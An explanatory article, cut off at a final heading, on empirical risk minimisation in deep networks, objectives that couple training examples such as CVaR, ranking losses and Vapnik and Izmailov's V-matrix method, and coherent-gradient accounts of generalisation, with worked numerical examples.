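# Empirical risk minimisation and objectives that couple training examples: generalisation and robustness in deep networks

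## What does empirical risk minimisation ask of a network?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual principle for training a machine learning model on labelled data. It means choosing, from a set of possible models, the one with the lowest average loss over the training examples. Engineers train most neural networks this way, from classifiers of photographs to language models that predict the next word. Each example contributes its own term to the average, so an error on one example adds the same amount whatever happens on the rest. Some researchers have proposed coupled objectives instead, in which the penalty for an error on one example depends on other examples. They usually hope to produce networks that perform better on unfamiliar data or under deliberate attack. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what ERM already achieves, and under what conditions.

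### An average of separate errors

Vapnik stated the learning problem in a form that textbooks still use in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991). A source draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a supervisor assigns a label y to each input, and a learning machine can implement a set of functions, from which training selects one. An example is a pair (x, y). A model is one function f from the set, which for a neural network means one setting of all its weights.

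A per-example loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that scores one prediction against its own label. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, lists the common choices. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The squared loss is the square of the residual, the difference between prediction and label, so a model that predicts 7 where the label is 10 pays 9. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh example:

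R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution. The empirical risk puts the n training examples in its place:

r(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

ERM selects the f with the smallest r(f), in the hope that R(f) is then also close to its minimum. Vapnik pointed out that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of ERM.

A network has far too many weights for anyone to solve for the minimum directly, so training goes by small steps. Minibatch gradient descent takes a random batch, say 100 examples out of 10,000, and works out how the loss on each would respond to a slight change in every weight. It averages these 100 gradients and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

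w ← w − η · (1/100) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

Here η is the step size. A hundred steps go through the data once, and training usually makes many passes. The shortcut works because the empirical risk is an average, so the mean gradient over a random batch equals, in expectation, the gradient over the whole training set. Coupled objectives do not automatically have this property, because the loss on an example in the batch may depend on examples outside it. For classifiers, the 0–1 loss gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights rarely changes a decision. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

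Vapnik illustrated empirical risk minimisation with a five-layer neural network, trained on 9,709 handwritten and printed digits from US postal data. It misread 5.1% of 2,007 test digits, while people misread about 2.5%. Methods that also limited the network's complexity reduced the error to 4.1% and 3.95%, and one that fitted the data region by region reached 3.3%. Digits are no longer a serious test, but the method is still used. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes the typical choice as either the empirical risk minimiser or a regularised version of it, which adds a penalty on complexity.

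### Some terms for success and failure

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A classifier that gets 1% of its training photographs wrong and 6% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. Interpolation means fitting every training example with zero error, as a ninth-degree polynomial can do for any ten points with different x-values. *Deep learning*, a 2021 survey, describes several settings in which models that interpolate noisy data predict very well, although statisticians long took such interpolation as a sign of trouble.

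Distribution shift and adversarial examples can both make a trained model fail in use. Distribution shift means that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from different distributions. Seldin's example is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then used to process Twitter. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. For instance, a network might label a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign after pixel changes too faint to notice.

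A kernel scores the similarity of two inputs and defines a space of smooth functions. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/b²) equals 1 when the inputs coincide, about 0.37 when they are a distance b apart, and about 0.0001 at three times that distance. With x′ fixed, the kernel is a bump centred at x′, and the smooth functions are weighted sums of such bumps. Several coupled objectives use a kernel to determine which examples influence one another.

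### A guarantee for a limited set of models

Suppose someone fixes a single model before looking at any data and then measures its error on n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, the probability that this training error differs from the true error by s or more is at most 2·exp(−2ns²). With 10,000 examples and s = 0.03, the bound is about three in a hundred million.

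Alquier stresses that this is not enough to justify ERM, because ERM selects its model after seeing the data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. A poor archer will probably miss, but if enough poor archers try out, one will hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen.

The remedy is to demand that training error be reliable for all candidates at once. If there are M of them, the probability that at least one misleads cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, 2M·exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for s gives the bound:

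|R(f) − r(f)| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n ) for every candidate f, with probability at least 1 − δ

With one million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, 2M/δ is 40 million, whose natural logarithm is 17.5. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000875, and the square root is just under 0.03. So training and true error differ by at most about 0.03 for all the candidates, including the one ERM selects. If that model gets 4% of the training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 7%. Its true error is also at most about 0.06 higher than the best candidate's, because its training error may be up to 0.03 too low and the best candidate's up to 0.03 too high.

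The number of candidates has little effect on the margin. The same calculation gives 0.014 for a single model and 0.040 for a trillion. Halving the margin, however, takes four times as many examples.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that the set of candidate functions is limited, and that the same loss function is used at test time as in the training average. It also requires the loss to have a known upper limit, which the 0–1 loss has and cross-entropy does not.

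The assumption that the number of candidates is limited does not hold for large networks. A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap is then about 33, even though the gap cannot exceed 1. Under this way of counting, 10,000 examples give no useful bound once a model has more than about 900 such weights.

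Seldin shows with a thought experiment that the worry does not come only from crude counting. Suppose there are 2n students, the task is to predict from a student's identity number whether their birthday falls on an even or odd date, and the candidates include every possible assignment of dates to numbers. After n draws, some candidate fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students remain unseen, and its predictions for them are no better than guesses, so its expected error is at least a quarter. Networks that can fit random labels are in a similar position.

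The set of candidates does not have to be finite. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set of models can label in every possible way. It is three for straight-line classifiers in the plane. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives the central theorem for two-class problems, which states that ERM is reliable for every possible distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The paper also reports the criticism, common by then, that this theory cannot explain why deep networks generalise as well as they do.

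*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) disputes this, arguing that some old bounds do work for large networks, including language models, provided they do not treat all candidates alike. These bounds divide the tolerated failure probability unevenly, giving larger shares to models that have short descriptions in a code fixed before anyone sees the data. The length of the selected model's description then replaces the logarithm of M. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, a model that takes 100 bits to describe has a true error at most 0.06 above its training error, however many longer models were available. At 10,000 bits the margin is 0.59, which is nearly worthless. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the intuition that a description much shorter than the number of examples is unlikely to encode arbitrary random labels. This seems a fair answer to the claim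 that size alone makes the theory fail. It does not explain why training should arrive at networks with short descriptions, and the average loss contains no term that rewards them.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption of one fixed distribution, and counting models more cleverly does not help. If a fifth of the inputs in use come from a source absent from the training data, the error rate can rise by up to 20 percentage points, and collecting more data from the old source does not prevent this. Dependence among the training examples causes a similar problem. If someone tosses a fair coin once and copies the result 10,000 times, the average of the 10,000 records is either 0 or 1, always half a unit from the true mean of 0.5. Thousands of frames from one video have the same problem to a lesser degree.

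The assumption about the loss fails when an attacker can alter the inputs. If the attacker can add any change d of size at most ε to an input x, the loss becomes the maximum of ℓ(f(x + d), y) over all such d, instead of ℓ(f(x), y). A low average of the original loss puts no useful limit on this one, and a classifier with 4% ordinary error could be wrong on every input under attack. But the attacked loss still depends on only one example and its label, so engineers can minimise its average over the training set. This is ERM with a harsher loss, so vulnerability to attack is not in itself an argument for coupling examples.

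### Is the principle incomplete, or confused?

The objections so far concern the conditions under which ERM works. Minka (2000), in *Empirical Risk Minimization is an incomplete inductive principle*, objected to the principle itself. He argued that ERM is incomplete because it uses the task's loss but ignores how the data were sampled.

ERM can lose accuracy by ignoring how the data were sampled. Suppose 100 measurements come from a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. The prediction of the next measurement with the least expected squared error is the centre of the interval. ERM over constant predictions returns the sample mean, which typically misses the centre by about 0.029. The midpoint between the smallest and largest measurements typically misses it by about 0.007. This midpoint minimises the largest residual, so an objective that is not an average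 does about four times better here, but only because the measurements really are uniform. One stray reading two units above the interval would move the midpoint by about one unit and the mean by about 0.025.

Minka also claimed that ERM is equivalent to Bayesian decision theory with one particular prior. A Bayesian starts with a prior over possible data distributions, updates it on the sample, and selects the model with the lowest expected loss under the updated belief. This reproduces ERM if the updated belief gives each of the n training examples a probability of 1/n of being the next one, and every other example a probability of zero. A Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, produces this belief in the limit as the prior's weight shrinks to zero. Minka cited related work by Muliere and Secchi that connects such priors with the bootstrap, which resamples from the data set.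 Taken literally, the belief is absurd because it rules out inputs that nobody has seen. ERM can make sensible predictions on new inputs only because the set of models is restricted, or because the training procedure favours some models over others that fit equally well. Vapnik also came to regard the choice of loss as an open question for learning theory.

A later dispute on the forum LessWrong raised some of the same issues. Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, called ERM fundamentally confused because it hides the probabilities from which its losses come. Suppose that labels equal f(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative log probability of the data is then a constant plus Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/2σ², so minimising the squared error amounts to maximum likelihood. Someone who starts from the loss never has to state the assumption about noise, though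 the independence of the noise makes the expression a sum over separate examples. Hoogland also complained that risk discards information. Two classifiers that always give opposite answers can both be right half the time and so have the same risk.

Vinayak Pathak, who has published on ERM, replied that it is "an amazingly elegant solution to the problem of PAC learning". PAC (probably approximately correct) learning means finding, with high probability and for any distribution, a model whose risk is close to the best available. Pathak cited Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as a step towards the one that matters. A learner that aims for good predictions may end up modelling the distribution, but the definition of the problem should not require it. Pathak granted that PAC learning may be a poor description of learning in the real world, and that networks seem to succeed in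 cases where PAC learning is provably impossible. Hoogland agreed with the reply and called his own post outdated and too eager to provoke. Pathak seems to have the stronger argument about ERM as a solution to PAC learning, but his defence applies only when the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

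## When does an objective couple training examples?

The way an objective is written can hide whether it is a sum over examples, as in ERM, so it helps to write it as a function J(f₁, …, fₙ) of the model's predictions on the n training inputs, treating the labels as constants.

### A test on the predictions

J is uncoupled if it is a sum φ₁(f₁) + … + φₙ(fₙ), in which each term depends on one prediction. If J is smooth, we can test this using the mixed second derivatives ∂²J/∂fᵢ∂fⱼ, where i ≠ j. For a sum of this form, ∂J/∂fᵢ depends only on fᵢ, so the mixed derivatives are all zero. If one is non-zero anywhere, the effect of changing fᵢ depends on the value of fⱼ, so J is coupled.

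The mixed-derivative check alone flags too many objectives as coupled. For two examples with residuals a and b, the average squared error (a² + b²)/2 has a mixed derivative of zero, but its logarithm has a mixed derivative of −4ab/(a² + b²)², which is −1 when both residuals are 1. The logarithm rises exactly when the average rises, so the same model minimises both. The definition therefore has to count an objective as coupled only if no strictly increasing transformation turns it into a sum of per-example terms.

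With three or more examples, we can often tell whether J is coupled without trying every transformation, by dividing its derivative with respect to fᵢ by its derivative with respect to fⱼ. An increasing transformation multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If J is an increasing transformation of a sum of per-example losses, the ratio therefore depends only on fᵢ and fⱼ. If changing a third prediction changes the ratio, J is coupled.

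An objective can emphasise hard examples without coupling them, even if its formula looks coupled. One example is ln((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ)), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. A small reduction in a loss of 3 lowers this objective about 7.4 times as much as the same reduction in a loss of 1. But because the logarithm is increasing, minimising the objective is equivalent to minimising the average of exp(ℓᵢ), which is ERM with a steeper per-example loss.

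Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, call a loss decomposable if it breaks into individual losses that can be calculated independently. They include losses that depend on rank, such as the average of the individual losses within a range of ranks. Under the stricter definition here, these losses are coupled, because whether an example enters the average depends on how well the model fits the others.

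### Four families of coupled objective

Some coupled objectives are functions of the list of losses. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), for instance, averages only the worst-fitted fraction q of the examples:

J = min over τ of { τ + (1/qn) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − τ, 0) }

With losses of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and q = ½, J is 3.5, and a small change to the loss of 1 has no effect. If the model improves the second example from 3 to 0.5, the loss of 1 moves into the worst half and begins to affect J. The examples are coupled only through the threshold τ. If τ is trained alongside the weights, the expression in braces is an ordinary average over examples, so random batches give unbiased gradients again. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst expected loss over distributions near the training distribution, also belongs to this family.

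Other proposals multiply residuals in pairs. With residuals rᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ and a kernel K, the objective is

J = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rᵢ rⱼ

The V-matrix method of Vapnik and Rauf Izmailov has this form. With two examples, suppose K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.5 between the two inputs. J is then 0.75 if both residuals are 1, and 0.25 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The sum of squared errors is 2 in both cases, but J is larger when the errors on similar inputs have the same sign.

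Ranking losses also work on pairs, but they compare predictions directly. One example from Hu and colleagues is the AUC loss, the fraction of positive–negative pairs in which the negative example gets the higher score, with ties counting half. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.1, one pair in four is in the wrong order and the loss is 0.25. How much the positive that scored 0.4 adds to the loss depends on the negatives' scores. Minimising this loss directly is NP-hard because it jumps whenever two scores change places, so most methods replace the jump with a smooth or piecewise-linear penalty on the difference in scores.

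Training a network directly on such a measure can greatly improve its score on that measure. *Optimizing Non-decomposable Measures with Deep Networks* (2018) optimised the lower of a classifier's accuracies on positive and negative examples. Its method exceeded 0.95, while a competing method stayed around 0.55. This is evidence for matching the training objective to the test measure, but it does not show whether coupling helps when the data change.

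A third family adds a penalty that compares environments, such as hospitals. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e and λ the strength of the penalty:

J = mean of Rₑ + λ · variance of Rₑ

Suppose a model has average losses of 0.1 and 0.5 at two hospitals, and the objective J is the mean of these losses plus λ times their variance, with λ = 5. The mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so J is 0.5. A model with a loss of 0.3 at both hospitals has the same mean but no variance, so its J is 0.3. The coupling is strong enough that slightly reducing the first model's loss at the better hospital alone increases J. Invariant risk minimisation also couples training examples, but with a different penalty.

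The last family compares representations, the vectors that a network computes in its inner layers. The test then applies to these vectors instead of the predictions. A contrastive loss, for example, pulls the representation zᵢ of an input towards that of an altered copy, zᵢ⁺, and pushes it away from the rest of the batch:

Jᵢ = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ⁺/T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/T) ]

The sum runs over the altered copy and the other examples, and T is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences between the products. Suppose T is 0.1, the product with the copy is 0.9, and there is one other example, with a product of 0.1. The loss is then 0.0003. If the other example's representation moves until its product is also 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69, although the representations of the first input and its copy have not moved.

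Coupling complicates the guarantees as well as the computation. The bounds for ERM start from averages of independent terms, but replacing one example in CVaR can move the threshold and so change what the others contribute. Futami and Fujisawa (2026) derive a bound for several coupled objectives in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*. Their setup has n pairs of examples, and a coin toss for each pair decides which example is used for training and which is held out. The expected difference between the objective on the two halves is at most L·√(2I), where I measures how much information the model's predictions give about the tosses and L measures how sensitive the objective is to the split.

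One of the criteria is multicalibration, which measures the largest average residual over subgroups and score ranges. Its L is at most 2/√n, or 0.02 with 10,000 pairs. If the predictions reveal every toss, I is about 6,900 and the bound is about 2.4, even though the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. So this guarantee can also be uninformative for a network that memorises its training set.

### Borderline cases

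Weight decay adds λ‖w‖², a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Dividing this penalty equally among the n examples' losses keeps the objective a sum of terms that each involve one example and the weights. When written in terms of predictions, however, the penalty can couple examples. In a linear model with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the smallest ‖w‖² that produces predictions f₁ and f₂ is ⅔(f₁² − f₁f₂ + f₂²). This is ⅔ when both predictions are 1, and 2 when they are 1 and −1. Weight decay therefore favours similar predictions on similar inputs, but it does not depend on the labels or make the loss from one error depend on another error.

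Data augmentation replaces each example's loss with the average loss over altered copies, such as crops or mirror images of a photograph, so the objective is still a sum over examples. Some methods also penalise differences between the predictions on two copies of the same input. This penalty couples the copies to each other but does not couple different original examples.

Mixup is harder to classify. It trains on blends of two examples, with the loss

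ℓ( f(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ )

where λ is now a mixing proportion between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Each term uses two training examples but scores only one prediction, the one at the blended input. Mixup is therefore ERM on an artificial data set made from pairs, and by this test it is uncoupled.

Batch normalisation makes examples interact inside the network by rescaling each internal signal using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch. A signal of 2 becomes 0 in a batch with values 1, 2 and 3, but about −1.2 in a batch with values 2, 5 and 8. The loss is still a sum over predictions, so the objective passes the test, but each prediction during training depends on the other inputs in the batch. After training, engineers normally replace the batch statistics with fixed averages, which removes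 this dependence.

Adversarial training, which minimises the average loss under attack, is uncoupled because the attacker picks a separate change d for each input. It would be coupled if the attacker picked a single d for the whole data set. The maximum would then be outside the sum, and the most damaging d would depend on all the predictions.

### Coupling through shared weights

Even under plain ERM, training on one example changes the predictions on others, because all predictions use the same weights. The linear model used earlier, f(x) = w·x, illustrates this with the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both labelled 1. The loss is half the squared residual, and all weights start at zero. The first two features each occur in one example, and the third occurs in both.

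A gradient step of size 0.5 on the first example alone moves the weights to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The first prediction goes from 0 to its target of 1. The second goes from 0 to 0.5, and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, although the step did not use that example. In general, a step on example i changes the prediction on example j by −η rᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ). If the second input were (0, 1, −1), the dot product would be −1, and the same step would move the second prediction to −0.5 and raise its loss to 1.125. If the inputs had no feature in common, the step would not change the second prediction.

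In a neural network, the dot product of the gradients of the two predictions replaces xᵢ·xⱼ, to a first approximation. Researchers also use the dot product of the two loss gradients, which Fort and colleagues named stiffness. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) explains that when this value is positive, a step that lowers one example's loss also lowers the other's.

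This dependence differs from the kind a coupled objective creates. The mixed derivatives of the squared error with respect to different predictions are zero everywhere, so the error of one prediction never depends on another prediction. The sharing affects which weights training reaches, and therefore what the model predicts on inputs outside the training set.

### Coherent gradients as an account of generalisation

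Networks can fit random labels, but when trained on real labels they usually do well on new data. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, traced the difference to how per-example gradients add up. A weight moves far when many examples push it in the same direction, but only a little when each example pushes a different weight. If 100 gradients have equal length, the loss initially falls 100 times faster when they all point the same way than when they are all perpendicular. The changes that many examples support should survive the removal of any one example, and learning procedures with that kind of stability generalise well.

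Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a six-weight linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one. On a fifth example, which has the shared feature and a new private one, the model predicts −0.8, and the label is −1. Without the shared feature, the model still fits all four training examples but predicts 0 on the fifth.

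Their measure of coherence is roughly the number of examples that benefit from a step on a given example, including that example. It is 2.5 with the shared feature and 1 without it. For a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, coherence in a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs stayed around 20 for most of the useful training and peaked at about 40. When they replaced the photographs with random pixels, it usually stayed below 5.

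These are correlations, so experiments that intervene in training are more informative. Chatterjee randomised some of the labels in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and the network learned the correctly labelled examples faster than the corrupted ones. He then clipped the most extreme per-example gradients separately for each weight, so that a few examples could no longer move a weight far on their own. When he clipped at least the two largest and two smallest values in each batch of 100, training accuracy never exceeded the share of correct labels, which is 77.5% when a quarter of the labels are randomised.

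Clipping each example's gradient takes too much computation for large networks. In *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions*, Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) instead took the median of three batch gradients for each weight. On ImageNet with half the labels randomised, a ResNet-18 trained this way learned the correctly labelled examples and largely failed to learn the others. A control that averaged the three gradients behaved almost exactly like ordinary training, so the difference came from the median. The median update couples examples even though the objective does not, and in general it is not the gradient of any objective.

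It is less clear how much this improves predictions on new data. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that the median reduced the generalisation gap in accuracy from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points on real ImageNet, and from 77.13 to 25.90 when they replaced half the training images with noise. But with the noise images, ordinary training reached 100% on the training set, which implies about 23% on the test set, while the median run stayed below 50% in training, which implies less than about 24% on the test set. Nearly all of the reduction in this second case came from failing to memorise the noise.

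Some coherence measurements are also hard for the theory to explain. With AlexNet, an older image classifier, coherence on random pixels reached 40. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that it was still about 1 in the first layer and concluded that an average over the whole network is too coarse a measure. In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020), Chatterjee reported values in the hundreds with completely random labels, where no generalisation is possible. He took this as confirmation that training favours common patterns, but also as a sign that the theory is incomplete. The generalisation bound that Chatterjee and Zielinski prove does not complete it. They call the bound extremely loose, and its coherence term matters only when nearly all gradients agree. A coherence of 40 in a sample of 50,000 is less than a thousandth of the value for full agreement.

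Some outside evidence fits a narrower version of the account. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) found that correctly labelled examples produced a total gradient only slightly larger than examples with shuffled labels did, and dominated only in the part of the gradient that depends on the labels. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* shows that larger starting weights can make a network memorise rather than generalise, and that gradients within a class become less aligned as this happens. The data are the same in those runs, so whether two examples reinforce each other depends on the network's state as well as the examples.

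More recent work often uses gradient alignment as a diagnostic. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) measures how far per-example gradients point along the network's weights, to track generalisation during training. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that faulty training shows up as low coherence. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) provides a more direct test. In its experiments, training with steps almost too large for the curvature of the loss gave an advantage to a group of outlying examples displaced in a common direction. The advantage collapsed when the displacements kept their size but had random directions, which suggests that it came from agreement between gradients rather than their size.

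## Why did Vapnik and Izmailov replace the sum of squared errors?

In *V-Matrix Method of Solving Statistical Inference Problems*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) wrote down an equation that the true answer must satisfy and measured how far a model is from satisfying it. This measure contains products of residuals from different examples, so the examples interact in their loss, although that was not their original aim.

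### An equation for the conditional probability

Suppose every label is 0 or 1. The quantity to estimate is then the conditional probability f(x) = P(y = 1 | x), such as the chance that a patient with test results x has diabetes. Least squares already aims at this, because the function with the lowest expected squared error is the true conditional probability, f₀. Vapnik, in the lecture *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, objected to what happens on a finite sample. The squared error on one example has three parts:

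(y − f)² = (y − f₀)² + (f₀ − f)² + 2(y − f₀)(f₀ − f)

The first part does not depend on the model, and the second is the one that should be small. The third averages to zero over the whole distribution but not over a training set, so a model can lower its training error by fitting chance variation in the labels.

Vapnik and Izmailov start instead from the definition of conditional probability, p(y = 1 | x) p(x) = p(x, y = 1). Densities are hard to estimate from a sample, so they add up both sides over all inputs up to a threshold t:

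∫ f(x) dF(x), taken over x ≤ t, = F(t, y = 1)

F(t) is the probability that an input is at most t, and F(t, y = 1) is the probability that it is at most t and also has the label 1. If 30% of patients have a glucose reading of at most 100, and 3% of all patients have both such a reading and diabetes, then f must average 0.1 over that 30%. With several input variables, each one must be at most the corresponding component of t.

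Nobody knows these two distributions, but counting gives good estimates of both. With one input variable and 10,000 examples, the chance that the counted version of F is off by more than 0.02 at any threshold is below 0.07%. Putting the counts into both sides gives

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ, with both sums over the examples with xᵢ ≤ t

So the model's expected number of positives below each threshold should match the actual number.

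Very different functions can come close to satisfying such an equation. The integral of the constant function 1 from 0 to t is t, and the integral of 1 + cos(1000x) over the same range is t + sin(1000t)/1000. These integrals never differ by more than 0.001, although the functions differ by as much as 1. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed and usually handle them by adding a penalty on rough functions. Vapnik and Izmailov rely on an earlier theorem by Stefanyuk and Vapnik that the penalised solutions converge to the true function if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the amount of data grows.

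### From the equation to pairs of residuals

Subtracting the right side from the left gives the running total of the residuals up to t, divided by n. A smooth model will rarely make this zero at every threshold, so the method squares it and integrates over t. Expanding the square produces a sum over pairs:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ rᵢ rⱼ = r′Vr / n²

The entry Vᵢⱼ measures the range of thresholds that lie above both inputs, because only there do both residuals belong to the total. If every coordinate of the data is bounded above by B, and all thresholds count equally, then

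Vᵢⱼ = Πₖ (B − max(xᵢᵏ, xⱼᵏ))

where k runs over the coordinates.

Suppose there are three examples with inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and B = 1. The rows of V are then (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The residuals (0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, −0.3, 0) both have a sum of squares of 0.18, but r′Vr is 0.207 for the first and 0.027 for the second. The running total of the residuals is 0.3 between 0.2 and 0.5 in both cases. From 0.5 to 1, it is 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second.

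So r′Vr is small when errors at neighbouring inputs cancel, and large when the model is wrong in the same direction across a region. The difference grows with the number of examples. For 100 inputs evenly spaced from 0 to 0.99, with residuals of size 0.1, the sum of squares is 1 whatever the signs. r′Vr is about 33.8 if all the residuals are positive and 0.005 if their signs alternate.

This suits estimating probabilities. Where the true probability is 0.7, a correct model has residuals of −0.3 on the positives and 0.7 on the negatives. Its squared errors are large, but its residuals roughly cancel within any sizeable group. If we split each residual into model error and label noise, however, r′Vr still contains products of the two, which is the part of the squared error that Vapnik objected to. Noise in a single label matters less, but a run of neighbouring labels that happen to be positive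 can still pull the model away from the true probability.

V also gives the three examples unequal weight. A residual of 0.3 on its own adds 0.072 to the objective at the input 0.2, 0.045 at 0.5 and 0.009 at 0.9, because an error at a smaller input stays in the running total for longer. If someone measured the same input from the other end, so that 0.2 became 0.8 and 0.9 became 0.1, the 0.072 would fall to 0.018 and the 0.009 would rise to 0.081. There is no obvious reason why the direction of the scale should matter this much.

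Vapnik and Izmailov offer other versions of V. One distributes the thresholds like the training data, so each factor of Vᵢⱼ is the share of training examples beyond both inputs in that coordinate. Another also divides by an estimate of the sampling variance, which gives more weight to thresholds where the counts are more reliable. In the lecture, Vapnik allowed any square-integrable function, such as a Gaussian bump, in place of the step at the threshold. V then depends mainly on the distance between two inputs, and most of the asymmetry disappears.

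The product over coordinates also makes the off-diagonal entries of V small relative to the diagonal ones when there are many coordinates. If inputs are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, each factor averages 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/3 off it. With ten coordinates, an off-diagonal entry is on average 0.017 times as large as a diagonal one, and with 100 coordinates about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ times. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that V can be almost diagonal when there are many coordinates, in which case the method reduces to weighted least squares. It then no longer couples the examples, and their weights can be extreme. With 100 coordinates, an example whose coordinates are all 0.4 weighs about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as much as one whose coordinates are all 0.6. Even a small image has hundreds of pixels, so this form of V seems unsuitable for raw images.

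### The solution with a kernel

Vapnik and Izmailov look for f among weighted sums of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, f(x) = Σ aᵢK(xᵢ, x). They add a penalty γa′Ka on rough functions, where K is now the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = (VK + γI)⁻¹Vy

When V is the identity matrix, this is kernel ridge regression, the standard kernel method for squared error. The full method also constrains predictions on the training inputs to lie between 0 and 1 and their average to equal the share of positives, so it needs a numerical solver.

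If V is invertible, we can rewrite the solution as a = (K + γV⁻¹)⁻¹y. V therefore affects the solution only through the penalty, and as γ shrinks to zero, both losses lead to the same function, which fits every label.

Maximum likelihood would also lead to the rewritten formula if the labels had Gaussian noise with covariance V⁻¹. In the three-point example, this covariance gives a correlation of about −0.76 between the noise at 0.2 and the noise at 0.5, so the errors in neighbouring labels would tend to have opposite signs, whereas errors in independently drawn labels are uncorrelated. For linear models with fixed inputs and uncorrelated noise of equal variance, the Gauss–Markov theorem says that the ordinary estimate has the lowest expected squared error among linear estimates with the same bias. Vapnik and Izmailov reply that the theorem treats the inputs as fixed, whereas their inputs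 are random and V uses information about where they fall. They describe the difference fairly, but it does not establish that V gives better estimates, so the case for V rests largely on experiments.

### The experiments of 2015

Vapnik and Izmailov compared the two methods on two artificial problems with a single input variable. The true conditional probability was monotonic in the first problem but not in the second. Both methods used the same kernel and constraints, and differed only in the matrix in the loss. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true functions, with γ chosen by six-fold cross-validation on the training set.

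| Training examples | Monotonic, V = I | Monotonic, V-matrix | Non-monotonic, V = I | Non-monotonic, V-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| 96 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.067 |
| 192 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 384 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.036 |

The V-matrix had the lower error every time, and its estimates were smoother. Vapnik and Izmailov also concluded that its advantage grows with the amount of data, but these results hardly support that. As the training set grew, the V-matrix reduced the error by 23%, 16%, 15% and 25% in the monotonic problem, and by 1%, 37%, 5% and 20% in the other problem.

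Vapnik and Izmailov repeated the comparison with γ chosen on 10,000 additional examples, which removes most of the luck from that choice. The largest gap in the table, 0.106 versus 0.067, shrank to 0.069 versus 0.066. With 192 examples of the monotonic problem, the errors were 0.054 and 0.053. Much of the benefit in the table therefore seems to come from cross-validation choosing a better γ when the loss uses V. With 384 monotonic examples, however, using V still reduced the error from 0.040 to 0.030.

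In the same work, Vapnik and Izmailov use a different method for distribution shift. They solve a similar integral equation to estimate the ratio of each input's density in use to its density in training. If night-time photographs are 10% of the training data and 50% of the photographs in use, the ratio is 5 for night-time photographs and about 0.56 for daytime ones. Vapnik and Izmailov then multiply each training loss by its ratio and minimise the weighted sum. Once the ratios are fixed, this is ERM with weights, and it assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

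### Learning using statistical invariants

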